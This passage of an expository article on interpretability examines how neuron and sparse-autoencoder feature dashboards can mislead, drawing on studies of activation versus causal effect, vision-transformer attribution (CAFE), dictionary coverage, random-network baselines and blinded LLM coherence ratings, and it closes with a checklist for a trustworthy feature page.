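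Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that some patterns carry over between sources. They checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single source, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, but only 7.4% showed it in both the novels and the question-answering passages.

The "neurons" in this experiment are coordinates of the final layer's output, not hidden units of an MLP, so the close match (80% and 82%) does not show that all neurons are arbitrary. But the experiment shows that a consistent set of top examples is weak evidence that a unit is meaningful, since random directions produce such sets about as often. Building the dashboard from several corpora would expose many of these mistakes.

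### Activation and effect

Even a perfect account of when a unit is active would not show what it does. Suppose two latents always have equal values, but removing the first changes the answer and removing the second does not. Both still correlate equally with the answer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves more generally that if an intervention moves a model's activations in a direction they never take on ordinary inputs, records of ordinary inputs cannot determine its effect.

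Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A score based on activations ranked one latent first for this kind of question, but removing it barely changed the probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, even though it changed the activations much less. They picked this example after their main analysis because it illustrated the problem well, so it is not typical evidence.

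The broader comparison covers four models and ten kinds of task. The researchers predicted the effect of removing a latent in two ways. One multiplied the latent's activation by the output's rate of change, much like the attribution scores in earlier sections. The other, a linear probe, fitted a straight line relating the latent's value to the output across many prompts. When removing a latent had any effect, the rate-of-change method predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%.

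The researchers also counted a prediction of no change as wrong, so a figure below 50% does not mean that the probe usually predicted the opposite effect. Predictions of no change were common because the probe used only the last token of the prompt, while many latents were active only on earlier tokens. The rate of change is still a much better guide than the probe, though it works best for small interventions. When the researchers pushed latents to five times their highest observed activation, predictions based on the rate of change were far off in most cases. A page should therefore state how large a change it tested.

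Huang, Geiger and colleagues found a similar gap for neuron descriptions. For example, they patched neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers and checked whether the model's answer to a numerical question changed as expected. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random neurons. Neurons chosen by how well their activations matched the relevant words had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for about 80% of the effect of patching the whole layer.

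Activation data can therefore help to find influential units, even when written descriptions based on that data do not. The patching test is also strict, because a neuron can respond reliably to numbers without controlling the model's answer. Its description would then be accurate about what activates the neuron but incomplete about its role.

### Evidence in another part of the image

Dashboards for image models usually highlight where a unit is most active. In a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches, attention moves information between patches, so a latent can be active on one patch because of something in another. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) describes a latent named "Despair". In one image, it was most active on an irrelevant background patch, but the evidence for it came from spilled pills elsewhere.

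Their remedy is concept-anchored feature explanation (CAFE). It starts from the latent's activation and works backward through the SAE's encoder and the transformer, dividing the activation among the inputs at each step. This gives every image patch a score, and the dashboard highlights the highest-scoring patches instead of the most active ones. For a latent in layer 22, the most active patches seemed arbitrarily placed. CAFE highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, which suggests that the latent represents "three".

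CAFE also helps with the class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image and has no position in it. A conventional page can show which images activate a class-token latent, but it has no patch to highlight. For one such latent, CAFE highlighted green areas throughout the images.

Kim and colleagues tested CAFE by starting with a blank image and adding patches in order of their scores. If the scores are right, the latent's activation should quickly return to its full value. Suppose an image has four patches and the full activation is 10. Adding patches in CAFE's order might give activations of 8, 9, 10 and 10, an average of 9.25. Adding the most active patches first might give 1, 2, 10 and 10, an average of 5.75. In their experiments on a CLIP image encoder, CAFE generally did better across layers than ranking patches by activation. The best version used a form of layer-wise relevance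 propagation adapted to attention.

This is good evidence that the highlighted patches can activate the latent, but other patches may also be able to. A mostly blank image is also unlike the images the model normally receives. People chose the names "Despair" and "three" after looking at a few images, so the names still need to be tested for recall and precision. The DePass example had a similar problem in text, where a climate-change latent was active on "change" mainly because of the earlier word "climate".

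### How much the page leaves out

In the cat example, the page should report the 800 active passages that its label does not cover. With SAE latents, the dictionary also does not fully reconstruct the layer, so part of the layer's activity appears on no latent's page. Researchers often report the share of variance that the dictionary does reconstruct.

A dictionary can miss most of the true directions even when it reconstructs a high share of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four kinds of SAE each reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three found 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were common ones. A set of dashboards could therefore account for most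 of a layer's activity but have no page for most of its features.

### Comparisons with random networks

A description score can be high even if the model being explained has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. It then used each description to judge whether the marked parts of a text were where the latent was active. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones.

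Latents from random models were usually active on only one token or a few and became no more complex in later layers, while latents from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A latent that is active only on the word "river" is easy to describe accurately, whether or not the model has learned anything about rivers. In another version of the experiment, each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, so words no longer had a consistent effect on the activations, and scores fell almost to chance.

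The description score was accurate in these tests, because the descriptions did match when the latents were active. But the score is not evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues say their results do not mean that SAEs fail to find meaningful features in trained models.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. When they held each latent's output direction close to a random starting direction, the average description score was 0.88, almost the same as a normal SAE's 0.90. But the encoder, which decides when a latent is active, could still learn. When they fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. So a latent is usually much harder to describe when random values decide when it is active.

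The directions in the first version were not very random either. They had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which leaves room for a similarity of about 0.6 with a useful direction. On a test of editing facts by changing latents, these SAEs scored 0.73, and normal ones scored 0.72. SAEs with completely fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, which is still surprisingly good, perhaps because training selects which latents to edit from more than 70,000. Baselines like these are useful on a dashboard because they show what a nearly random unit would score.

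### What blinded ratings can establish

Some researchers use language models to rate how coherent a unit's examples are. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) compared a standard SAE with one that stores far fewer numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each rated 25 latents from each SAE on a scale of 1 to 5, with the source SAE hidden. The smaller SAE averaged 3.72 and the standard one 3.59. The two models' ratings of individual latents correlated at 0.74.

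Hiding the source prevents a model from favoring one method by name, and the correlation suggests that the ratings are not mostly noise. But both models judge the latents from examples, so poorly chosen examples can mislead both in the same way. For instance, they might well have agreed that each list for BERT's neuron 221 was coherent. A coherence rating also doesn't measure recall, precision or effect.

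The comparison is also imprecise because it uses only 25 latents per SAE. Each average has a margin of 0.19. If these margins are standard errors, the difference of 0.13 has a standard error of about 0.27, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of 0.25 points.

### Problems that grow with dimension

Many of these failures affect pages for neurons, directions and subspaces. Any of these units can look consistent on one corpus and different on another, be active without affecting the output, or respond to evidence elsewhere. Competition for a limited number of active slots affects SAE latents and grouped dictionaries, but not ordinary MLP neurons. A neuron page can still have a similar problem if it counts the neuron as active only above a threshold.

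Recall is harder to show for a subspace because a few examples cover less of it. A page that shows one example at each end of each axis needs two examples for a single neuron and 256 for a 128-dimensional subspace. Even those 256 would not show what combinations of axes represent.

Ranking by length also becomes less useful. Suppose irrelevant variation has a standard deviation of 1 along every axis of a 128-dimensional subspace. The activation's length is then typically about 11.3, varying by about 0.7 between inputs. A feature that adds 3 along one axis is easy to see on that axis but raises the typical length only to about 11.7. Most of the examples at the top of the page could be there because of irrelevant variation.

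The label "days of the week" could get a perfect score for predicting when a subspace is active, even though it doesn't show which day each position represents. Testing whether a page shows this subspace faithfully requires people or models to use the page to match texts to positions. Larger units are somewhat harder to describe, as Dalili and Mahdavi found with their six-dimensional groups.

A subspace's effects are also harder to summarise, because different positions in it can have effects that cancel out when averaged, as on the weekday circle.

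### A page that would pass

Changing the label alone cannot fix the cat page. Suppose the corpus has 4,000 passages about cars, of which 800 activate the unit. Changing the label to "cats and cars" raises recall from 20% to 100% but lowers precision from 40% to 22%, because only 1,000 of the 4,500 passages that fit the new label activate the unit. The page needs separate counts for cats and cars, and examples of both that don't activate the unit.

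To pass every part of the test, a page would show:

- examples from the full range of activations, with the share of all activity that the label covers
- inputs that fit the label but do not activate the unit, with their share of all inputs that fit
- both shares again on a different kind of text or image
- the measured effect on the output of a change of stated size, next to the effect of an equally large change along a random direction in the same layer
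- the part of each input that caused the activation, as well as the place where the unit was active
- examples of activity that the label does not explain and, for a learned dictionary, the reconstruction error
- the description score of a comparable unit from a random network

For a subspace, the page would give these results separately for different regions, such as each day on the weekday circle.
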